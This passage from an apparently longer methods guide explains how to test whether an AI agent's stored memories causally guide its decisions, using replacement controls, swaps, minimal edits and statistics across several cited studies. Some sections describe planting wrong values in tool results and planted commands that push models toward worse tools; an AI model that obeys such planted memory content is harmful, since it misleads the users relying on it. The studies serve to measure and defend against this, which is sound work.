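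That division depends on which change comes first. If the system keeps all ten facts but still selects the most recent, the added access adds nothing, and the better selection rule then adds the full 68.7 points. The two changes work together, so no single division of the gain is correct. The table of all four combinations is more informative than either division.

Clues in the test material can also produce a gain. Huang's earlier evaluation put a literal marker on the distractors, the facts that no question asked about. To measure the marker's effect, Huang used questions that didn't identify any fact, so matching them to the facts should have been useless. Adding the marker still raised the success of the word-matching rule by 9 to 10 points. The rule scored each fact by the share of words it had in common with the question, so the marker lowered the distractors' scores.

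A more sophisticated retriever excluded every distractor even without the marker, because the distractors concerned different subjects from the other facts. It was in effect choosing three of the seven remaining facts at random. Random choice would succeed 3/7 of the time, or 42.9%, and the retriever succeeded 42.0% of the time. A test of coding agents would have the same flaw if only the useful notes began with the word "Lesson", because a system could learn to retrieve them without matching their content to the task.

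## Separating what a memory says from the fact that it is there

In the invented replay, deleting the note reduced serial proposals from 31 of 40 to 12 of 40. The deletion removed the advice about the database, but it also removed 63 characters of text, a non-empty search result, and a mention of the integration tests while the agent was working on a rounding error. Any of these could have caused part of the difference. For example, an agent might test more cautiously after reading any saved note, because notes often record past trouble.

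To test whether a memory's content mattered, the investigator changes the content but keeps a memory in the input. Each replacement either keeps one feature of the original memory and drops the advice, or keeps the advice and changes a feature. The table gives invented results for two agents, with 40 runs in each cell.

| What the model receives | Question it helps answer | Serial runs, agent that follows the advice | Serial runs, agent that reacts to any note |
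|---|---|---|---|
| The original note | | 31 | 31 |
| Nothing in its place | Did the note matter at all? | 12 | 12 |
| Neutral replacement: "Write the commit messages in the present tense; they feed a changelog." | Would any note of similar length and format do? | 13 | 29 |
| Irrelevant item from the same store: "The product photos come in two sizes." | Would any genuine memory do? | 14 | 28 |
| General warning: "Take care with the integration tests; they have failed before." | Was the note only a reminder to be careful? | 19 | 30 |
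| Shuffled item: "a database run share at integration they one time the tests a" | Are the words enough without the sentence? | 16 | 28 |
| Swap: "Run the integration tests in parallel; each has its own database." | Does the choice follow opposite advice? | 5 | 29 |
| Minimal edit: "Run the integration tests four at a time; they share a database." | Does the word "one" matter? | 9 | 30 |
| The original note, typed into the developer's request | Does it matter that the advice came from a memory search? | 33 | 31 |

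Deleting the note has the same effect on both agents, 47.5 percentage points, so deletion alone can't distinguish them. The second agent runs the tests serially in 28 to 31 of 40 runs whatever the note contains, which shows that the presence of the memory influenced its decision but the advice about the database didn't.

The first agent behaves almost the same with the neutral replacement as with nothing, so length and format have very little effect. The general warning produces six more serial runs than the neutral replacement, which suggests a reminder to be careful accounts for about 15 of the 45 points between the neutral replacement and the original note. The other 30 points depend on more specific content. This split assumes the effects add up, which they may not.

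The serial share is 65 percentage points (26 runs) higher with the original note than with the swap, but that difference includes the swap's own effect. Compared with the neutral replacement, the original raises the share by 45 points and the swap lowers it by 20.

The comparisons in the table don't test whether the note's position in the input matters. To test this, the investigator can move both the original note and the neutral replacement to another place and check whether the difference between their effects on the decision changes.

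### Memories without usable advice

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these replacements to agents that learn from past tasks. It distinguishes raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier successful attempt, from condensed experience, a short lesson drawn from such attempts. The test note is condensed experience. The study covers 13 language models, four memory systems and nine sets of tasks.

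For raw experience, the researchers left the heading empty, shuffled the steps, or substituted a record from an unrelated task. For condensed experience, they left the heading empty, corrupted parts of the text, substituted an irrelevant statement such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with symbols. They also removed each kind of experience together with its heading.

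Changing the raw records often had a large effect. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B-A22B succeeded on 78.4% of tasks with its memory intact and 47.8% with irrelevant reference records. It still succeeded on 77.6% when symbols replaced the condensed lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of records from the team's own earlier runs lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. The shuffled records contained the same words as the originals, so having those words in memory wasn't enough to maintain the success rate.

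The result most relevant to the test note comes from ReasoningBank, a memory system that supplies only condensed lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. A researcher who only removed the lessons would have credited their advice, but much of the benefit may have come from having a block of text under the lessons' heading.

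The heading may have an effect even with nothing under it, so leaving it empty is a different condition from removing it. Zhao and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In the Qwen3 models, emptying the condensed section raised its estimated contribution in the early layers, but the increase faded in later ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents depend on raw experience and often disregard condensed experience. Their evidence is weaker for individual decisions, for several reasons:

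- Some replacements may do harm of their own. In the published example of an irrelevant record, the question concerns the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". A fall in success could come from imitating this bad example as well as from losing the good one.
- The published example of a corrupted lesson replaces a few words with error markers and leaves most of the advice readable. An agent that followed the rest would perform normally.
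- The main measure is task success, which can stay the same when a lesson helps with some tasks and hurts with others. In one case, an agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was visible, and reported a refund of $2,126.32. Without the lessons it opened an order, found a total of $365.42 and passed.

Raw experience didn't always matter either. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and 63 to 65 with the raw records emptied, shuffled or replaced. The model could probably answer many of the questions from its training alone.

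### Advice that belongs to another decision

Irrelevant sentences and symbols differ from a useful memory in many ways, so a stricter control supplies real, well-formed advice that belongs to a different decision. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) built a system that stores tested corrections, then changed which decisions received them. For example, a stored correction may change "age > 18" to "age >= 18" because an earlier query was supposed to find people aged at least 18. The same correction would damage a query for people strictly over 18.

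The study compared three ways of retrieving memory records with no retrieval. Matched retrieval looks for records that fit the current situation, random retrieval ignores the situation, and shuffled retrieval assigns records to the wrong decisions. The study tested gpt-oss-120b in a ReAct agent, which alternates between actions and feedback, and a Reflexion agent, which also writes reflections on its earlier attempts.

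| Retrieval | Change in score, ReAct | Change in score, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Shuffled | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Matched | +18.5 points | +8.2 points |

A valid correction in the input therefore helped very little unless it fitted the decision. The system also has a trained selector that can skip a record, so the three conditions may have differed in how often a record reached the model.

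Pu and colleagues found that shuffled records changed 0.21 actions per retrieved record, not far below the 0.29 for matched records. But 0.17 of the 0.21 changes were harmful, compared with 0.03 of the 0.29. Counting changes alone would have shown that the shuffled memories were nearly as influential as the matched ones, but not that their influence was mostly harmful.

A swapped-in memory can match the original even more closely, sharing its author, subject and style. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) used such swaps to test whether lessons written after bad luck lead agents to abandon good choices. Each of 256 invented workplace tasks offered two tools, and a log showed that one had been more reliable over hundreds of runs. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A new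 session of the same model then received the log, the earlier run's result and one memory item, and chose a tool.

Six of the eight memory conditions were lessons. Three sets of writing instructions each produced a matched lesson, written from the outcome the new session was told about, and a swapped lesson, written from the opposite outcome. The other two conditions were an irrelevant fact and a planted command to use the worse tool, with no reason given. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

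| Writing instructions | Matched lesson, from the failure | Swapped lesson, from a success |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| One set for both outcomes, with an option to recommend no change | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the irrelevant fact and 17.6% of the time with the planted command. The study collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

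The reported failure could itself have made the models avoid the better tool, so the main analysis subtracts twice. It takes the difference between a reported failure and a reported success when the model has a matched lesson, and subtracts the same difference when the model has the irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. Every session included the complete log, so the lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools. The lesson's text still changed the model's choice. Neither the presence of a memory nor the reported failure by itself explains the change. When a model received the failure lesson after a reported success, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

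These conditions can't show which part of the lesson was responsible, because a failure lesson both gives advice and mentions the failure a second time. Nakayashiki says the missing control is a memory item that records the failure without interpreting it or recommending anything. For the test note, the equivalent would be "Two integration tests failed while using the same database."

The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases with the failure lesson and 4.3% with the irrelevant fact, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in the conditions used for the main comparison. The effect was 4.2 points in tasks whose log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points in the others. Without that statement, a model might reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. A lucky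 success with the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.2 points).

Planted commands were a poor substitute for ordinary lessons. Kimi K3 chose the worse tool in none of its 1,024 answers to the planted command, but in 12.5% of cases with a failure lesson. An investigator who tested this model only with the command "Always run the tests in parallel" might wrongly conclude that its memories don't affect its choices.

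### The same claim in another wrapper

A memory usually reaches an agent as a tool result, with a record number, a date and other fields around it. This formatting may make an unverified note look like the result of a reliable lookup. An investigator can test whether the format matters by presenting the same claim in a tool result and in plain text.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, did this in three studies with Claude Opus 5. The model had to report the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked enough evidence. Messages in its input contained a wrong code, and Bronder counted how often the model answered with that code.

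| Where the wrong code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result with extra fields that marked it as unchecked | 15 of 24 | | |
| A plain-text record announced in advance | | | 60 of 60 |

The opening message told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result supplied it. The model had no instruction to consult the assistant's statement. This difference could explain the findings of the first two studies even if tool results carry no special authority.

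The third study corrected this imbalance. The opening message named two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and told the model to inspect both. Bronder varied which record concerned the item in question. The model accepted the plain-text record every time, so the tool format was unnecessary in this setting. Both acceptance rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference, so the results don't show that the formats are equivalent. The model also always received the tool result first, because Anthropic's message format requires it.

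In the first study, marking the record as unchecked didn't stop the model from accepting the wrong code about as often as it did without the extra fields. When the record was correct, the model used the code in only 3 of 12 cases with the fields, compared with 11 of 12 without them. The study added all ten fields together, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

Bronder also found that the wording of the planted answer may matter. In the first study, the model accepted the wrong code "SABLE" from a plain tool result in 8 of 8 cases and "AMBER" in 2 of 8. The samples are tiny, but the difference is a reason to write several versions of each replacement. Otherwise, an unusual phrase in the replacement for the test note could cause the result by itself.

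### Small edits with large effects

A minimal edit keeps almost everything about a memory the same, so it can rule out length and general style as explanations. Nakayashiki (2026) tested such edits in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*. In the basic setup, a model inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions and may open the full source record behind one of them before it acts. The experiments measured which record the model asked for.

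In one experiment, the memory store described two plans, and a field containing "A" or "B" indicated which was active. Changing that letter moved the model's request by 78.0 percentage points (95% interval 74.3 to 81.7), which was 93% of the effect of stating the plan in a sentence. A correction to the analysis had reversed the result first reported. Nakayashiki then registered the corrected measure before rerunning the experiment and obtained 81.7 points (interval 78.3 to 85.0). The corrected result is therefore unlikely to have come from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

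The character had a large effect, even though it didn't make the input longer, because it changed which plan the rest of the input identified as current. But the experiment doesn't establish how the model got from the character to the record, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim a mechanism for any of the results. Similarly, if changing "one" to "four" in the test note changes the command, the investigator knows that the edit mattered but not whether the agent reasoned about shared databases.

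Other experiments kept the target record the same and changed how a field in the store referred to it. The field contained either the record's identifier or a description of the same length, "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take". Six models asked for the target record in 56.2% of runs with the identifier, 91.2% with the description, and 1.7% without the field. On nine other models, the description's advantage was only 7.2 percentage points and did not pass the test specified in advance. A memory's wording can therefore matter even when its intended meaning stays the same, but how much it matters depends on the model.

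A third set of edits added a short phrase to the description. The phrases in the table all have the same number of characters, and each cell shows in how many of 40 runs the model requested the target record.

| Text of the field | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Description with "(as stated)" | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| Description with the target's identifier | 3 | 0 | 40 |
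| Description with another record's identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Opus 5, "(as stated)" looks like a good neutral control because it adds length without changing the result. With Fable 5, the same phrase almost eliminated requests for the target. A phrase that seems empty to the investigator may still affect a model, so the investigator has to test it on the model being studied.

The last row shows why a changed action is ambiguous. Both models reacted to the new identifier, but only GPT-5.6 Sol followed it, switching to the other record in all 40 runs. Opus 5 stopped asking for the target but never asked for the other record.

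### Changing an action and guiding it

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) bases a test for robots on this distinction. In the main example, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty and everything the robot can observe is the same whichever tray the block came from, so only its memory of the earlier movement indicates which tray is right.

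For each pair of histories, the researchers have the robot perform the task to create both, let a separate memory form from each, and return the robot to an identical situation. They check that all inputs other than memory match exactly. They then run the controller once with each memory, using the same random seed, and save the actions before scoring them.

Their procedure asks four questions, each stricter than the last:

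1. **Sensitivity:** does changing the memory change the action?
2. **Choice:** does the action move towards the tray that the memory indicates?
3. **Value:** does having the right memory improve physical progress towards the right tray?
4. **Reliability:** are the choices correct for both memories in a pair and for every random seed?

Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions taken with the two memories. A scoring rule Y₀ gives +1 if an action chooses the option that is right under the first history, −1 if it chooses the other one, and 0 if the choice is unclear. Y₁ does the same for the second history. The score for choice is the average over all pairs and seeds of

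F = ½ [Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)].

A controller that always follows its memory scores 1. One that always picks the same tray is right under one history and wrong under the other, so it scores 0, even if the memory changes the exact path of its arm.

The third question uses V₀ and V₁, which measure progress towards the right target under each history:

U = ½ [V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)].

This compares the right memory with the wrong one in both situations. A positive average means the right memory helped, even if the robot still often chose wrongly.

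Zhang and colleagues applied the test to a controller that had completed 20 of 20 ordinary trials of the tray task and 19 of 20 trials of a task in which it swaps two blocks.

| Measure | Returning a block | Exchanging two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which memory changed the action | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Choice score, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value score, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
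| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In the block-exchange task, changing the memory changed every action but never the chosen option. A coding agent would show the same pattern if swapping the test note changed its command from four parallel workers to eight. The command text would differ every time, although the agent had chosen parallel tests in both cases. The investigator therefore needs a rule for classifying commands as serial or parallel, as well as a measure of whether the text changed.

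The controller's high success rate is consistent with this result, because a robot can correct an early mistake later in the task. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that memory influenced a particular choice.

A fully reliable pair in the tray task requires six correct choices, one for each combination of two memories and three seeds. If each choice had an independent 72.9% chance of being correct, the probability of getting all six right would be 0.729⁶, or about 15%. That would give about 10 reliable pairs out of 64. The controller had 20 because its errors were concentrated at one target location, where it chose correctly in only 11.5% of cases, compared with at least 86.5% at each of the other three.

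A further experiment tested whether irrelevant differences in history could explain the result. For each original tray, the robot took one of two detours unrelated to where the block belonged. It chose correctly in 75.3% of cases after one detour and 75.7% after the other, and the detour's effects stayed within limits set in advance. This is stronger evidence that the detour had little effect than the lack of a statistically significant difference, which might only mean that the experiment was too small.

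The same distinction appeared on a physical two-armed robot, though the robot performed much worse. It selected the correct tray in 6 of 32 runs, selected the wrong one in 6 and made no selection in 19. When the researchers swapped the memories in 16 matched comparisons, the direction of movement followed the swap in three, stayed the same in nine and changed the opposite way in three. Changing the random seed altered the planned joint positions about nine times as much as changing the memory did.

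Memory had a clearer effect when the researchers replaced it during simulated runs with a history from another run that pointed to the opposite tray. In all 48 continuations, the controller went to the tray indicated by the new history and failed the original task. A second controller gave the same result. Clearing the memory instead of replacing it sent the first controller towards that tray much less often, so the replacement's content mattered.

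These continuations also show how an early measurement can miss an effect. In a related test, the first actions after an early replacement were all too ambiguous to classify, but all 24 continuations later followed the tray in the memory they had received. Scoring the test command only at call 8 would likewise be too early.

### Swaps that contradict the situation

A common objection to swaps is that they create situations the model would rarely face. If the test files clearly connect to one database, the swapped note "each has its own database" contradicts them. An agent might then distrust its memory or inspect the configuration more closely, which would show how it handles a contradiction rather than how it uses an ordinary note. The minimal edit "four at a time; they share a database" has a similar problem, because a shared database is a reason not to run the files four at a time.

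The robot experiment answers this objection with two genuine histories that lead to the same present. Neither memory conflicts with anything the robot can observe. An investigator could do the same for the test note by making two copies of the project whose database settings are on an external server:

1. In one copy, all the tests share a database. An earlier session runs into collisions and writes the original note.
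2. In the other copy, each test has its own database. An earlier session confirms this and writes the opposite note.
3. The investigator restores the visible files and the conversation to the same state in both copies, and gives the agent one of the two notes.

Each note is then true in its own copy and consistent with the rest of the agent's input. The investigator also knows which command is correct in each copy, so the experiment can test whether each note moves the agent toward the correct command.

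This design removes the contradiction, but exact matches may be unusual, which can leave doubt about how far its result applies. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often different histories lead to identical situations, and they couldn't reproduce their 24 block-exchange pairs in ordinary runs.

Replacing a memory can also disturb the model, whatever the new memory contains, as Luo and colleagues' robot experiment suggested. Researchers can test for this by removing the original memory and putting it back by the same procedure. When Zhang and colleagues reinstalled a run's own history, one controller succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations and the other in 47 of 48, so the act of replacement didn't cause the large effect of the opposite history.

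Bronder's third study offers a simpler design for text. Both versions of the input contain two records, and the versions differ only in which item each record is about. For the test note, one version could contain "Run the integration tests one at a time" and "Run the image jobs in parallel", while the other contains "Run the image jobs one at a time" and "Run the integration tests in parallel". Both inputs then have the same words and length, and both contain memories. The investigator would still have to make sure that the visible files don't contradict either version.

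*Lessons from Luck* has a milder form of the problem. The swapped lessons were genuine, but a lesson written after a success appeared next to a report that the previous run had failed. Nakayashiki therefore makes no claim about how an ideal reader should respond to that combination. The main calculation uses only matched lessons and the irrelevant fact, so it avoids the mismatch.

Some contradictions are realistic because notes become outdated. If the tests stopped sharing a database last week, an agent may well find an old note that conflicts with the current files. Swapping in a contradictory note can then test whether the agent follows outdated advice, but the result shouldn't be used to judge how much a note that agrees with the files influences the agent.

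## Chance variation, missing effects and claims about one decision

In the invented replay, the agent proposed the serial command in 31 of 40 runs with the note and 12 of 40 without it. The investigator would have learned very little from a single run of each version, because the command can vary from run to run even when the agent's notes stay the same.

### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models often produce different outputs from the same input, even at temperature 0, with no random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the software adds up long lists of numbers.

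The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Such differences usually don't affect the output, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. The model then computes the rest of its response from text that includes that token.

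*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites the laboratory's main result. The laboratory ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When it used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) later measured how often batching changes a token in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even a low rate per token can affect many long responses. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated solutions differed in at least one token before training intended to reduce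 the problem.

A quick check can miss this variation. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching never changed the gap between the two leading scores when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap at more than half the steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose output changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. Deleting the test note shortens the input, so the versions with and without it may not vary by the same amount.

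Like batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors change a model's responses, especially if the model reasons at length (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes, because a seed controls the sampling and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

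An investigator who runs the model on their own hardware can avoid most of the problem with software such as the deterministic mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *GYROval* (2026) reports that such modes reduce the server's throughput by roughly a third and that hosted services don't guarantee identical outputs. The arithmetic can also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but its effect on the test command there is probably small compared with that of ordinary sampling.

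### The background rate of change

Whatever the source of the variation, the investigator can measure it by replaying the unchanged input. The background rate of change is how often two such runs lead to different decisions. With the note in the input, the agent proposes the serial command 77.5% of the time, so two runs will differ in

2 × 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.35,

or 35% of pairs. A run with the note and a run without it will differ in

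0.775 × 0.700 + 0.225 × 0.300 = 0.61,

or 61% of pairs. "Removing the note changed the command in 61% of cases" would therefore be a misleading summary, because more than half as many changes occur when the investigator removes nothing.

Luo and colleagues found a high background rate of changed outcomes in a simulated robot. They had it carry out 202 tasks and then repeat them with identical instructions. The outcome changed in 54 tasks (26.7%). The overall success rate changed much less, because 30 successes became failures and 24 failures became successes. When the researchers instead changed one byte of each instruction, 51 outcomes (25.2%) changed. Without the identical repeats, this trivial edit would have seemed to alter a quarter of the outcomes. Because of the high background rate, the researchers didn't test how replacing memories affected the robot's physical success in these tasks.

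The background rate for a coding agent includes variation from its tools, such as a search that returns different results or a test that sometimes fails. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this variation by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Simulated tools make it easier to measure the model's own variation, but real tools give a better estimate of how the deployed agent behaves.

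Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than the background level found by replaying a run unchanged. That rule is sensible for a count of changed outputs but would be too strict for a difference between two shares, because chance changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. With enough runs, an investigator could establish that a note raises the serial share by 10 percentage points even if 35% of unchanged replays give a different output.

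### How precise forty runs are

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. For the difference between 31 of 40 and 12 of 40, it is

√(0.775 × 0.225 / 40 + 0.300 × 0.700 / 40) = 0.098.

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate:

0.475 ± 1.96 × 0.098, or about 0.28 to 0.67.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of experiments. The note clearly made the serial command more likely for this input, but the increase could plausibly be as small as 28 percentage points or as large as 67. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs, or 160 per version.

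The investigator may do better by pairing each run that includes the note with a similar run that doesn't. The invented results below have the same totals as before.

| | Serial without the note | Not serial without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Serial with the note | 11 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Not serial with the note | 1 pair | 8 pairs |

McNemar's test uses only the 21 discordant pairs, those with different decisions, because if the note made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 1 would then be as unlikely as getting at most one head or at most one tail in 21 tosses of a fair coin, about 1 in 48,000. The pairing also lowers the standard error from 0.098 to 0.087. Matching runs arbitrarily, for example by the order in which they finished, wouldn't improve precision.

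Using the same random draws for both runs in a pair can make them more similar. A sampler chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and finding which token's range contains it. If the whole decision were one such choice, a draw below 0.775 would produce the serial command if the note were present, and a draw below 0.300 would produce it without the note. With a shared draw, the two runs would differ only if the number fell between 0.300 and 0.775.

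Real commands consist of many tokens, and changing the probability of one token shifts the ranges of the tokens after it in the sampler's list. Mahale simulated pairs of distributions that differed by 18% of their total probability. The best possible matching method chose the same token from both distributions 82% of the time. When both distributions used the same draw, the tokens matched between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending largely on the number of possible tokens. The distributions didn't come from a language model, so the exact percentages may not apply to one. Poor matching doesn't bias the comparison, but it removes most of the gain in precision.

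### Forty runs of one task

Forty runs from one recorded input show how the note affects that decision, but not how it affects coding tasks in general. Another project may have a README file that gives the same advice, or tests that fail for a different reason. An investigator who wants to generalise has to sample tasks as well as runs.

Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) shows how a small set of examples can mislead. Memory systems often shorten what they store, which can remove a qualifier such as "unconfirmed". Kwon wrote each claim in two versions, one with the qualifier in a labelled field and one with it in brackets, then had a model compress both and checked whether the qualifier remained.

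The first experiment used ten claims, all about office work. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that the advantage of labelled fields disappeared when the unit of analysis was the claim rather than the individual run. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the labelled field did better for four claims and worse for five, and its average advantage was 3.7 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

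Kwon then tested 60 claims of seven kinds. The labelled field did better for 37 claims, worse for two and the same for the other 21. The average advantage was 15.8 points, with a 95% interval of 10.8 to 20.6, calculated with each claim as one unit. Kwon fixed the prediction and decision rule before a replication, in which the advantage was 15.6 points.

The claim was the right unit to count in both experiments, but ten claims of one kind were too few to conclude that there was no effect. They also suggested a difference between model families that disappeared in the larger experiment. That experiment had 360 pairs per model but only 60 claims, because each claim went through two levels of compression three times. Running the original ten claims hundreds of times would have made the result more precise only for those ten.

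The same trade-off applies to the test note. Suppose its influence varies between projects with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the investigator can run each version 400 times. Running each version 40 times on each of 10 projects would estimate the average influence with a standard error of about 10 points, if runs vary within each project as they do in the example. Running each version four times on each of 100 projects would reduce the standard error to about 4.3 points.

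Setting the temperature to 0 can worsen the problem of having few tasks. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Miller in which doing so raises a variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The same numbers arise if the probability of a serial command is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across projects and the choice is a single token. At temperature 0, each project's probability becomes either 0 or 1, so the projects differ more, and repeating the runs can't reduce that variation.

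### When no effect appears

If the agent had proposed the serial command in 20 of 40 runs with the note and 18 of 40 without it, the difference would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −17 to +27. The investigator could report that the experiment detected no effect, but not that the note had no influence, because the results would be compatible with an effect as large as 27 points.

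To support a claim of little or no influence, the investigator must choose an equivalence margin, the largest influence that wouldn't matter, and show that the interval lies entirely inside it. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which is the same as ruling out an effect beyond each end of the margin at the 5% level. If both serial shares are near 50% and the margin is 7.5 points, the investigator needs about 760 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing, even if the note has no influence.

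Failing to detect an effect does not show that the effect is small, as results from Luo and colleagues illustrate. In one group of robot tasks, the controller succeeded in 47 of 72 trials with its memory and 40 of 72 without it. The estimated benefit was 9.7 percentage points, but the interval ran from −7.3 to +25.8, so the memory could have made a large difference or none.

In a task where a robot had to find the right cup after its camera went dark, memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5% over 200 pairs. The experiment detected an effect, since memory did better in nine of the ten pairs whose outcomes differed, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). But the effect was small. The upper limit on the benefit was 7.7 points, below the 10 points that the researchers had set beforehand as their criterion.

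The paper's main test of whether a memory's content mattered used tasks in which a robot had to touch an object of the right colour. The table shows how often each intervention changed success into failure, or failure into success, in 388 pairs.

| What the researchers did to the memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Repeated the run exactly | 0% |
| Made the smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
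| Installed a different record with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Installed a record with a different colour | 14.2% |

The small numerical change was a sham intervention that used the same installation procedure as the replacements but left the remembered colour unchanged. The 14.2% is barely higher than the results for the sham change or for records of the same colour. It would look like strong evidence that the robot used the remembered colour if it were compared only with exact repeats.

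Averaged over the two tasks, a replacement with a different colour changed the outcome 1.0 percentage point more often than a replacement with the same colour. The 90% interval was −2.3 to +4.4 points, within the ±7.5 margin the researchers had preregistered. They could therefore conclude that changing the colour through their procedure had an additional effect smaller than 7.5 points. They did not show whether the robot used or ignored the remembered colour, and the experiment could not rule out a smaller effect.

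One limit is that every memory read at the point of decision selected at least one replacement record in its original form in only 70 to 83% of runs. Some of the other reads probably returned replacement content that the system had merged with other records, so the true delivery rate may have been higher. The equivalent check for the test note is that its text must appear in the relevant request in every run with the note and in none without it.

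The robot also had little need for its memory, because the task showed the colour again on the second attempt. Its success rates were close to chance, at 34.0% with three colours and 23.5% with five, so the experiment can't show much about how its controller uses a fact.

The margin was also wide, at about half of the 14.2% change rate. Luo and colleagues had chosen it assuming that same-colour replacements would change 5% of outcomes, but the actual figure was 13.1%. When they recalculated with a more realistic rate, the experiment had a 70% chance of passing the equivalence test if the true additional effect was 2.5 points, and a 29% chance if it was 5 points.

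They also ran a positive control, an experiment with an effect they had created themselves. They altered the robot's movements by an amount that depended on the colour in memory. The measurement didn't detect the three smallest alterations, but the two largest produced differences of 7.2 and 8.8 points, so it could detect a large enough effect. Because the researchers altered the movements directly, the control didn't test whether a changed memory would affect the movements.

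Finding no effect in a single run is even weaker evidence that the memory had no influence, including when the compared versions of the run share random draws. In a simple simulation by Mahale, a retrieved value affects the outcome both directly and through a later action. The action usually follows the retrieved value but does the opposite in one run in ten. When the two routes have equal weight, their effects cancel exactly in those runs, so changing the retrieved value leaves the outcome the same even though the value still acts through both routes.

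### From average influence to one decision

The replays estimate how much the note changed the probability of a serial command. A developer may also want to know whether this particular serial proposal would have occurred without the note. Nobody can observe that, because the same run can't happen both with and without the note. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived limits on the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause.

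Each possible run from this input can be classified by what the agent would do with the note and what it would do without it. In the replays, 77.5% of runs are serial with the note and 30% are serial without it. Many combinations fit those totals, and the limits come from the two extremes, which the table shows.

| What the agent would do | Fewest decisions that needed the note | Most decisions that needed the note |
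|---|---|---|
| Propose serial with or without the note | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| Propose serial only with the note | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Propose serial only without the note | 0% | 22.5% |
| Never propose serial | 22.5% | 0% |

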